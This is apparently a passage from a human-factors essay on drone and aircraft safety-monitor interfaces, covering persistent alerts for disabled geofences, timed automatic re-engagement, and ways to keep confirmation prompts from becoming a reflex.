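If automatic thrust control disengages by itself, the FAA recommends that the visual message stay until the crew cancel it. If a pilot switches the system off, the message may disappear after a minimum time, as long as there was also a sound. This is reasonable for thrust, because pilots soon notice if nobody is controlling it. But an aircraft can fly normally for an hour without its safety monitor, as the Legacy did without its collision avoidance. The message for a disabled monitor should therefore remain while the monitor is off,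 even after the operator silences the sound.

It is easy to stop noticing a message that never changes, as the NTSB feared with the lamp on Hageland's panel. The display could add how long the monitor has been off and what it would do if switched on now, such as "Geofence off for 6 minutes; would return if switched on". It could draw attention again when the monitor's response would change. A reminder is most useful just before the drone leaves the safe set, when the operator can still switch the monitor on without a sudden manoeuvre.

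Drones can measure how close they are to that moment. Ancel and colleagues describe an obstacle margin that reads 100% at twice the minimum distance, 0% at the minimum distance and −100% when a collision is imminent. Safeguard gives two levels of geofence warning, and operators can adjust how early the first one comes. A disabled monitor could keep sending both kinds of warning to the operator.

Reminders can also be timed to the task. If the pilot disabled the monitor to inspect a mast, the reminder could appear when the drone leaves the mast or starts the next leg of the mission. This seems better than a reminder every five minutes, which might appear at the busiest point of the inspection.

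### Should the monitor come back by itself?

A timer solves the problem of forgetting to switch a monitor back on, and the NTSB recommended something similar for terrain warnings after the Hageland crash. ArduPilot's *Plane* (2017), a bug report, shows why it's needed. It describes a geofence that the software could switch off for landing. If the pilot then abandoned the landing, the fence stayed off for the rest of the flight.

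When the timer runs out, it should start the re-engagement check rather than switch the monitor on directly, because the aircraft may be in an unsuitable state. If the aircraft passes, the monitor can give notice and then engage. If the aircraft fails, the interface should alert the operator and keep checking until it is in a suitable state.

The FAA similarly allows automatic thrust to "wake up" to protect an aircraft from an unsafe speed. It expects the change to be smooth, and wants the crew to see clearly that the system has engaged and why. The same conditions would suit a monitor that switches itself back on.

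It also matters when the monitor is switched back on. ArduPilot can enable an aeroplane's fence automatically at several points, but the ArduPilot manual now recommends doing so only when the operator arms the aircraft, and warns that the other options can have undesirable results for keeping the aircraft inside its fence. Arming is a good moment because the aircraft is normally still on the ground, where a refusal does little harm.

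An operator may have a good reason to keep the monitor off for longer, such as a faulty sensor. They should be able to extend the timer, but only for a limited time and with a stated reason. If a sensor is known to be faulty, the monitor should not switch back on automatically until the fault has cleared.

### When confirmation becomes a reflex

Asking "Are you sure?" every time is the easiest check to add, but crews will probably learn to press "yes" without reading, especially if the message always looks the same. If a test crew re-engages the monitor ten times per flight and one engagement in 200 is unsafe, the crew will confirm about 199 safe engagements for each unsafe one, which will occur about once every 20 flights.

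The interface should therefore ask for confirmation only when the operator has something to decide. If the aircraft passes all six steps and the monitor would not change its course, one press should be enough. The FAA similarly recommends that pilots be able to engage an autopilot with a single switch action. If the monitor would intervene, the message should name the manoeuvre, and the operator should have to select it rather than press the usual button again, because choosing between "brake" and "stay off" takes more thought than agreeing to a warning.

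When most of its protections trigger, PX4 by default holds the drone's position for a set time before the main response begins. This gives the operator "time to notice what is happening" and change modes if the response is wrong. This delay works for a multirotor that can safely hover, but not for an aircraft that has to turn immediately to avoid a collision.

These suggestions about attention and habit need testing with operators. Hobbs and colleagues proposed their Have Leash alert without trying it on pilots, and the drone manuals describe how the software behaves, not whether operators use it correctly. A simulator experiment could give one group an alert and another a check that refuses unsafe engagements and offers a recovery. It should include many safe engagements before the first unsafe one, so that participants can form a habit. The researchers could compare how far the drone went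 outside its fence and how long each group left the monitor off. They should measure time off because a check that prevents bad engagements could still make flights less safe if it annoys operators so much that they don't switch the monitor back on.
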